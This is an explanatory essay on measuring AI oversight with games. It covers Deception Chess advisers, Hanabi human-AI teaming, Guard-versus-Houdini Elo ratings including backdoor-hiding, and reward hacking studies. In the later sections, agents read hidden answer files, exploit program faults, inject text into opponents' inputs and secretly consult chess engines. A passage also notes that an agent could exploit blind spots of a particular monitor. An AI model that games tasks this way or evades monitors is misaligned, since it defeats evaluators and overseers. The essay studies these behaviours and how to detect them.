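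The clearest example came on move 21. Zane, the honest adviser, wanted Alex to move his queen to d5. Aphyer, one of the dishonest advisers, also thought this was the best move, so he falsely claimed to worry that the queen might get trapped there. Alex believed him and played a more cautious move. When they checked the game with an engine, they found that the queen really could have been trapped and that the cautious move was best. Aphyer writes in *Deception Chess* that the largest effect of his advice was to save Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

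Alex was right to listen to Aphyer if we label the decision by the quality of the move, but wrong if we label it by whether he identified the honest adviser. The win is consistent with both judgments, and looking only at the win would also miss advice that did harm. On move 17, Alex followed a suggestion from the other dishonest adviser and made his first big mistake. Komodo later made several mistakes of its own, including giving away a pawn for nothing, and Alex won easily.

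Aphyer had planned to give Alex almost entirely honest advice until Alex trusted him, and then betray him. Komodo's position collapsed before Aphyer could do this, so Alex's misplaced trust did him little harm in this game. He might have lost to a stronger opponent because of it.

Alex had concentrated on comparing moves instead of testing the advisers. He treated agreement among all three as a strong signal and avoided risky-looking positions, even when most advisers recommended them. He found it much easier to evaluate moves than to come up with them, and he could recognise many suggestions as good that he would not have thought of himself.

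Zane considered the result encouraging but listed several reasons for caution:

- The difference in skill was smaller than he wanted, and the result might not hold for a beginner advised by a world champion.
- The game had a short time limit of three hours in total.
- A deceptive AI would probably not correct an honest adviser's mistake by accident.
- The dishonest advisers gave mostly good advice in the first half, whereas an AI might have many more chances to deceive, and one success could be enough.
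- It was only one game.

In game 2, the advisers had a larger advantage over the player, Max, and the dishonest ones did much better. On move 22, Blake, a dishonest adviser, urged Max to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was running out of time and took the rook immediately, which let his opponent capture his queen. The opponent checkmated him 12 moves later.

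Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. Alex had won despite trusting the wrong adviser, and Max had lost even though he judged his more accurately. A researcher who used the results to measure how well each player identified the liars would have wrongly ranked Alex above Max.

Max's loss had other causes too. He was unfamiliar with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisers had suggested. Zane regarded this confusion as a flaw in the experiment. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who rely on AI advisers will also misunderstand things and that a good adviser should anticipate this. The loss is relevant to whether the whole arrangement protects a beginner, but it is weak evidence about whether Max could recognise bad advice.

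Another reader suggested using an opponent weaker than the player. A loss would then be stronger evidence that the advice had done harm, though a win would prove little.

### Testing a single move

Another suggestion, from a reader, was to use single positions instead of whole games. The experimenter would choose a position where strong players agree on the best move but weaker players are unsure. The advisers would argue for different moves, the player would choose one, and the experimenter would compare that move with the strong players' choice.

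This would remove the effects of the opponent's mistakes and the player's other moves. An experimenter could also collect many decisions in the time one game takes. The player could no longer work out who was honest by seeing how earlier advice had turned out. The reader thought this made the test more realistic, because people may not get such feedback when they rely on AI advice about important matters.

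But a single move also removes part of the deception, because Aphyer's plan to build trust and betray it later would be impossible. The experimenter also has to limit the discussion, because with enough time the advisers could play out the rest of the game in their arguments.

As in a sandwiching experiment, the label comes from strong players, and the test leaves out the positions that divide them.

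Richard Willis tried a similar format in *AI debate*, which he posted on 22 November 2023. He gave readers two chess positions and asked them to choose moves as if they were playing a serious game, without computer analysis. For one position, he wrote a debate between two imaginary AIs in advance, so every reader saw the same arguments. He aimed the test at players with an international rating below about 1500.

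### Partners in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together and share one score. They try to build five piles, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see the others' cards but not their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to give a limited hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, up to 25, and the game ends early after three wrongly played cards.

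A hint is useful only if the partner understands it. If a player gives a good hint and the partner misreads it, the team loses points, and the score does not show who was at fault.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects scores for many agents from earlier work, including two-player scores for four agents trained by reinforcement learning.

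| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other AI agents | With people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The scores come from studies with different conditions, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 24 to 3 is too large for those conditions to explain. Agents that train with copies of themselves can develop conventions that other partners don't know. For example, some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

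#### Preferences that scores did not explain

Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer. The participants didn't know which agent they were playing with. Scores didn't differ significantly between the two agents, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player.

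Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, the highest score anyone achieved with it, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Over three games with each agent, their totals were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

Their ratings of the team's play correlated weakly with the score (about 0.28), and their ratings of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with it. This may be partly because a person can blame a low score on the cards or on their own mistakes. Experienced players rated Other-Play worse than beginners did, and may also have been more frustrated when it ignored hints that an experienced human partner would have understood.

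#### A larger study with eight agents

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for properties of an agent that would predict how people rate it. The team first had AI agents play 125 games in each pairing, then chose eight agents to play with 241 people.

| Agent | How it chooses moves | Score with a copy of itself | Score with unrelated agents |
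| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RandomBot | At random | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| HolmesBot | Written rules | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| SmartBot | Written rules | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| Any-Play | Learned, with search | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| Other-Play | Learned, with search | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | Learned | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | Learned | 23.4 | 14.8 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | Learned | 24.2 | 13.5 |

The level 1 Off-Belief agent relies on the facts of the game, not on conventions. Each higher-level agent assumes its partner plays like an agent one level below.

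Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers excluded the first game of each set. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to want good teammates. After each set, they rated their agreement with eight statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers added six of these ratings, including those on trust, predictability and mutual understanding, to get a teamwork rating, which they report as ranging from 0 to 35.

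They then compared this rating with several objective measures. In the next table, a correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, except in the coordination row, which uses a curve.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating | Without RandomBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
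| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Coordination between consecutive actions | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

People tended to give higher ratings after higher scores, but the correlation was only 0.35 with RandomBot included, so the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without RandomBot, it accounted for about 4%.

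Ratings and scores agreed at the extremes. RandomBot had the lowest ratings, while the Off-Belief agents scored well with people and received some of the highest ratings. Their results also showed that people can prefer a learned agent to one with written rules, which the 2021 experiment had left open.

The choice of partner changes how Other-Play and Any-Play rank. They scored highest with unrelated AI agents, but with people they did worse than the Off-Belief agents and received low ratings. An overseer who disliked them would look wrong if a researcher measured success with the AI partners and right if the researcher measured it with human partners. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that scores with unrelated partners could have predicted the ratings better or worse with a different selection of AI agents.

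They also highlight that agents' scores with other AI agents sometimes predicted human ratings better than their scores with the people themselves. This comparison favours the AI scores, because each is an average over many games, whereas a person's score came from only three. Luck with the cards would weaken the correlation between a person's score and their ratings even if people cared a great deal about how well an agent played. With only eight agents, one unusual agent can also change a correlation considerably, as removing RandomBot shows.

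#### Moves that people found questionable

The researchers gave participants a button to mark their partner agent's last move as questionable. They compared the clicks with two kinds of obvious mistake: discarding a card that the agent's information showed was playable, and playing a card that its information showed was not. The first mistake accounted for 13% of clicks after discards, and the second for 43% of clicks after plays.

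In the analysis without RandomBot, an increase of one percentage point in needless discards was associated with a 9-point fall in the teamwork rating. This probably exaggerates the effect of a single mistake. No agent in this analysis made such a discard on more than about 0.5% of turns, so a full percentage point is outside the observed range. Agents that made this mistake more often may also have had other faults.

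Neither study measures approved failures directly. People can call an agent predictable without expecting it to score well, and their own play may have caused the low score. To measure oversight in Hanabi, a researcher could ask people to predict how many points an agent would score with another person, then test the predictions by having the agent play with several people.

### Separating the overseer from the opponent

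An Elo rating corrects a player's results for the strength of the opponents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, uses Elo ratings for games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, called Houdini. Each language model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The difference between the two players' ratings gives the Guard's expected score, by the same formula as in chess. The Guard should win half the time if the ratings are equal, about 91% of the time if it is rated 400 points higher, and about 9% if it is rated 400 points lower. The researchers record how often each Guard beats each Houdini, then find the ratings that make those results most likely. Only differences between ratings matter, as with the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons.

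Here is an invented example with two Guards and two Houdinis.

| | Houdini X, rated 1000 | Houdini Y, rated 1300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard A, rated 1100 | A wins 64% | A wins 24% |
| Guard B, rated 1000 | B wins 50% | B wins 15% |

Suppose A plays only against Y and B only against X. A would win 24% of its games and B would win 50%, so B would seem to be the better overseer. The ratings correct this, but only if enough of the Guards and Houdinis have played one another. With just those two pairings, nobody could tell whether A was weak or Y was strong.

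#### Nim, Mafia and Debate

Engels and colleagues first tested how a model's general ability relates to its skill in a simple version of the game Nim. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, because they can answer each number the opponent adds with one that makes the two sum to five. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers rated them by their results.

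Below a certain level of general ability, the ratings stayed low. Above it, they rose steadily until the models found the winning strategy, then levelled off and could no longer distinguish a good player from a better one. The researchers took their measure of general ability from Chatbot Arena, which they warn may partly reflect human preferences rather than intelligence.

In Mafia, the evidence that detection improved faster than deception comes from comparing these two ratings. But all five villagers share one result, so the rating does not show which of them found the culprit. The researchers note that the pattern might change if the players in a game differed in ability.

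In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge plays the Guard. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The researchers expected this because the debaters oppose each other, so persuasive arguments are available for both answers. Results were similar on two of three other question sets, and on the third neither role's rating changed much. Each set had only 20 questions.

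Even separate ratings can combine different skills. In another game, Houdini had to hide a harmful function, or backdoor, in a computer program. More capable models earned higher Houdini ratings mainly because their backdoors worked more often. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape the Guard. Someone who looked only at the ratings might conclude that more capable models were better at deception.

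#### When one rating is not enough

The Elo formula assumes that a stronger player has an advantage over every weaker one. This fails in games like rock paper scissors. Suppose agent A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If they play one another equally often, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing.

Overseers can have the same problem. In the next invented example, one Guard is good at checking calculations and the other at checking quotations.

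| | Houdini that falsifies calculations | Houdini that invents quotations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard that checks calculations | Guard wins 80% | Guard wins 20% |
| Guard that checks quotations | Guard wins 20% | Guard wins 80% |

Choosing the right Guard raises the win rate from 20% to 80%, but the ratings don't reflect this. Both Guards get the same rating, as do both Houdinis. An agent that learns which Guard it faces could exploit the difference between Guards by making the kind of error that its Guard tends to miss.

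A researcher can check for this by comparing the predicted win rates with the recorded ones. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the results for each pair are more informative than the ratings. Engels and colleagues publish win rates for all their pairs of models, so readers can make this comparison.

### Comparing the remedies

Researchers can reduce the influence of other participants in several ways.

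| Remedy | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the same partner or opponent | Comparing agents under the same conditions | The result may not hold with anyone else |
| Rotate partners or opponents | Estimating average performance | The average depends on who is in the group |
| Replace one participant and keep the others | Estimating how much that participant changes the result | The change may depend on the others, and people learn between games |
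| Score individual decisions | Judging work without waiting for the shared result | Someone must know which decisions are good |

A fixed partner is the simplest choice. Engels and colleagues also compare all their Guards against the same version of GPT-4o. But an agent that trains with one partner may learn that partner's habits instead of getting better at the game. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained Hanabi agents with several rule-based partners. Most learned to play well only with partners they had seen in training, although one training partner led to a much more general way of playing. A fixed partner is therefore safer for testing than for training, and the test should include at least one partner the agent has not trained with.

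Testing an agent with several partners shows whether its success depends on a particular one. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes a Hanabi study in which each of 94 people played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. This design compares partners for the same person, so differences in skill between people matter less. Reporting results for each partner is better than reporting only an average, because an agent that scores 20 with half its partners and 4 with the rest has the same average as one that always scores 12.

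Replacing one participant and comparing the scores comes closest to measuring that participant's contribution. If a Hanabi team scores 18 with an agent and 15 with a reference agent, the agent has added three points for that team. It might lower another team's score. Similarly, replacing the clue "shore" with "sail" gains one word with Ana and loses two with Ben, so no single number describes the clue's contribution with both partners.

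This method works best when the other participants are programs that the researcher can reset, because people remember earlier games. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores were higher in the second set of games than in the first, probably because participants were learning. Siu and colleagues varied the order of the agents so that neither would benefit more from this learning. The cards dealt also differed from game to game, which caused some of the differences between individual participants' scores.

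A researcher can measure an adviser's contribution by saving a position and having the same player program continue from it with and without the adviser. If the player ignores the advice, both versions should give about the same result, and the adviser gets no credit for the win. This comparison measures only how much the advice helps that player, so excellent advice that the player can't interpret also gets no credit.

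Researchers can judge the advice itself by scoring the recommended moves, using centipawn loss in chess or counting obvious mistakes in Hanabi, such as discarding a card known to be playable. These scores don't depend on how a partner or opponent plays later. However, a list of obvious mistakes misses subtler errors, and people can reject brilliant moves. Siu and colleagues mention move 37 in the match between Lee Sedol and the go program AlphaGo, a move that people first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive.

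In a cooperative game, even a good evaluator needs to know how the partner plays to judge a move. A Hanabi hint that follows a convention is excellent with a partner who knows the convention but useless with one who doesn't. A researcher who compares two hints while holding the upcoming cards fixed should therefore hold the partner fixed too. Repeating the comparison with several partners shows whether an overseer was right to approve the hint in general or only for a partner who understands it.

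## Wins obtained by going around the game

An agent that gets an undeserved win through luck or an excellent partner still has to play the game, but one that can access the computer's files may not have to. In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. Suppose an agent finds a file that contains the word, makes two ordinary guesses and then enters the answer. The game records a win, and an overseer who sees only the guesses approves the play. Approval and outcome agree, but neither shows that the agent didn't work out the word.

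Measures that compare approval with outcome don't detect wins obtained by going around the game, and they give a lower score to an overseer who notices and rejects them. In an invented example, an agent wins 60 of 100 games, 20 of them by reading the answer. Overseer X approves all 60 wins and nothing else, while Overseer Y approves only the 40 wins in which the agent didn't read the answer. X's judgements match the outcome in all 100 games and Y's match in only 80, so Y scores worse.

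| | Overseer X | Overseer Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |
| Approval-success gap, counting all 60 wins | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Approval-success gap, counting only the 40 honest wins | +0.20 | 0.00 |

A third of the agent's wins came from going around the game. Overseer X approved every win, including these, while overseer Y rejected these and made no mistakes. Scoring the overseers against the game's record would give X a perfect score and count Y's correct rejections as errors.

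An agent trained on the recorded result instead of on approval can still learn to go around the game, because it earns the same reward for reading the answer as for working it out. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the correct final state but violates mandatory constraints.

### Opportunities planted in text games

Researchers usually look for illegitimate wins after the game, either by reading the record themselves, which is slow, or by having a language model read it, which is less reliable. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead planted opportunities to cheat, so that a program could detect when an agent took one.

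Hack-Verifiable TextArena adds a simulated file system to an existing collection of text games. The agent can look through the files without using a turn. In single-player games, it may find a file with the answer or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it may find the opponent's private instructions or a way to insert text into what the opponent sees. The test software raises a flag when the agent takes one of these opportunities.

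Twelve language models each played 21 games. Each model had five runs per game, and in each run it played the game three times in a row, with memory of the earlier plays. The hack rate is the share of runs with at least one flag.

| Opportunity | Average hack rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File with the answer | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Fault in the program | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
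| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |
| Average of the four | 17.2% | 8.5% | 28.5% |

How often a model exploited one type of opportunity was a poor predictor of how often it exploited another. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited program faults less than any other model, but it inserted text for the opponent in 31.4% of runs, while no other model exceeded 5.7%.

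Each model's hack rate is imprecise because only five games had program faults, and each model had at most 25 runs on those games. If 10 of those 25 runs contain a flag, the hack rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 59%.

A run with one hacked game also counts the same as a run with three, so the 17.2% average means that agents hacked between 6% and 17% of individual games. To compare flags with an overseer's verdicts on individual games, a researcher needs to know which games were flagged.

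### What makes hacking more likely

Roth and colleagues gave five of the models increasingly difficult versions of Wordle and two other puzzles. In Wordle, they reduced the number of allowed guesses from six to two. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles.

Telling the models to follow the rules lowered the hack rate, and explicitly forbidding hacks lowered it further but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under more pressure.

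In a later study of 89 command-line tasks, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) warned agents in general terms that the environment might contain a vulnerability and told them to avoid it. With this warning, GPT-5.6 Sol's hack rate fell from 34.5% to 15.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 47.7% to 59.8%.

The description of the task can matter as much as a prohibition. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a chess test in which an agent could secretly consult a chess engine. When the original prompt described the test as measuring the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of 20 runs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed that sentence to refer to chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. The researchers think the original sentence set an obviously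 impossible task, which left the agents unsure what the user wanted. A model's hack rate may therefore change a great deal with the prompt.

Roth and colleagues had three models each play 20 runs of ten consecutive Wordle games. The models often needed several games to discover where the answer was hidden, but after the first hack they almost always hacked again. The paper calls hacking "addictive", although a simpler explanation is that the models already knew where to find the answer.

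An agent can also have a low hack rate because it never finds the opportunity to hack. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the Wordle answer in every run when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to search for it. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score on their test shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

### The hack-free win rate

To measure how well agents play without hacking, Roth and colleagues report the hack-free win rate. For each of the three games in a run, they calculate

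P(the agent wins | the game has no flag),

then average the three results. The twelve models had an average hack-free win rate of 52.1%.

Hacking can make an agent look more skilled on this measure. Suppose two equally skilled agents each play 50 easy games and 50 hard ones. Without hacking, each would win 90% of the easy games and 20% of the hard ones. One agent never hacks, while the other hacks in 40 of the hard games and wins all 40.

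| | Easy games | Hard games | Hack-free win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that never hacks | 45 wins in 50 | 10 wins in 50 | 55% |
| Agent that hacks in 40 hard games | 45 wins in 50 | 2 wins in 10 | 78% |

The second agent's rate is higher only because most of the hard games are excluded. Counting its hacked games as losses would give 47%, which is too low, because it would have won about eight of them without hacking. Comparing the agents separately on easy and hard games shows they are equally good.

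Roth and colleagues define the rate for one game at a time, which removes some of this effect. But one Sudoku can be harder than another, and an agent may hack only when it is stuck. In the games with a hidden answer, Grok 4.1 Fast's hack-free win rate was 66% and GPT-5.4's was 60%. Grok hacked in 56.3% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in none, so we can't tell whether Grok was better at these games or whether the runs it didn't hack had easier puzzles.

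METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced the same problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
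| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these estimates robust.

The same selection effect can distort a hack rate that covers only successful attempts. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found violations in 73% of the coding tasks Claude Fable 5 passed but only 11% of those Fable 5.1 passed. A model that stops cheating may fail the task instead, which removes that task from its hack rate. On the tasks both models passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%. Selection therefore explains about 7 of the 62 percentage points between the models.

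A cleaner way to measure honest skill is to remove the opportunity to go around the game and have the agent play the same games again. But the researcher has to check that the agent can no longer reach the answer. In one coding task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used, but another copy of the protected material remained readable, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts.

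### What a flag proves

In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a flag proves that an agent opened a planted file or took another action on the researchers' list, but not that the agent knew this was wrong or won because of it.

The instructions required agents to follow the game's rules but did not specify which files they could read. In two-player games, the instructions also mentioned summaries of earlier matches, which were in the same part of the file system as the planted files. An agent looking for the summaries could therefore have opened a planted file without meaning to cheat. Roth and colleagues deliberately left the limits unclear because real instructions rarely list everything an agent must not do.

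Other researchers define hacking differently. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* counts merely reading test files as hacking, but *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not. Phan and colleagues allow an agent to notice a clue that leads to a hidden answer, but count opening the answer as cheating. Hack rates from different studies may therefore differ even if the agents behave the same way.

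Roth and colleagues cite as evidence of intent that some agents hacked repeatedly and that some acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. They concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a less capable one may trigger a program fault by mistake. This is a serious limitation because program faults produced the highest hack rate. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B triggered them in 40% and 36% of runs but never took any other kind of opportunity. These two models may have exploited the faults deliberately, or they may have made illegal moves by mistake that the faulty program accepted.

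A flag also doesn't show whether the agent disclosed what it did. In one of the command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 read a file containing the reference solution, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. An overseer who read that report could make an informed decision, but couldn't have done so if the agent had hidden its behaviour.

Not every hack helps an agent win. Reading a hidden answer consistently raised the win rate, but some of the other opportunities to cheat had little effect. *BenchShield* (2026), which examines exploits in agent tests, found that existing records almost never established whether an attempted exploit had affected the reward. In a game, a researcher could test this by saving the position just before the agent opens the file with the answer, removing the file, and having the agent continue several times. If it still wins 80% of the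 time, the file probably made little difference.

Flags can also miss cheating, because the program checks only for the planted opportunities. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni describe their flags as "sound but not complete" and conclude that their hack rates are a lower bound. However, if some of the flagged accesses were innocent, the real rate could be lower than the reported one. The researchers also deliberately placed the opportunities within reach, so the rates do not measure how common illegitimate wins are in ordinary games.

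### Recording whether the agent followed the rules

An experiment therefore needs to record whether the agent obtained the result within the rules, as well as approval and outcome. The four combinations of approval and outcome still describe games played within the rules, and the new record adds four more for games in which the agent went outside them.

| Overseer | Result | What happened outside the rules | How it looks without the third record |
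| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | Win | The agent won illegitimately and the overseer missed or accepted it | Approved success |
| Rejected | Win | The agent won illegitimately, and the overseer may have noticed | Rejected success |
| Approved | Loss | The agent broke the rules and still lost, but the overseer approved | Approved failure |
| Rejected | Loss | The agent broke the rules and still lost, and the overseer rejected the play | Rejected failure |

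The overseer should give a reason for each verdict, because someone may reject an illegitimate win just because they disliked the moves. The researcher should also note whether the overseer could see how the agent used files. If the overseer saw only the moves, a mistaken approval may reflect missing information rather than poor judgment.

Losses in which the agent tried to cheat are worth recording separately from other losses, because a failed attempt may succeed next time. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer systems, distinguishes between suspicious attempts, exploits, and exploits that earn the reward.

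Planted opportunities to cheat can supply part of this record automatically, but someone other than the overseer being tested has to judge the rest. Luo and colleagues call a pass a violation only if evidence shows how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected the grade or was meant to. They use two other labels, one for legitimate passes and one for passes that the agent did not earn but that lack enough evidence of cheating. When two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts, they agreed on 31.

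The record should therefore allow for unclear cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose, and lists eleven borderline cases separately. A game study could do the same and report legitimate wins as a range. If an agent wins 60 games, of which 15 are illegitimate and 5 unclear, it has between 40 and 45 legitimate wins.
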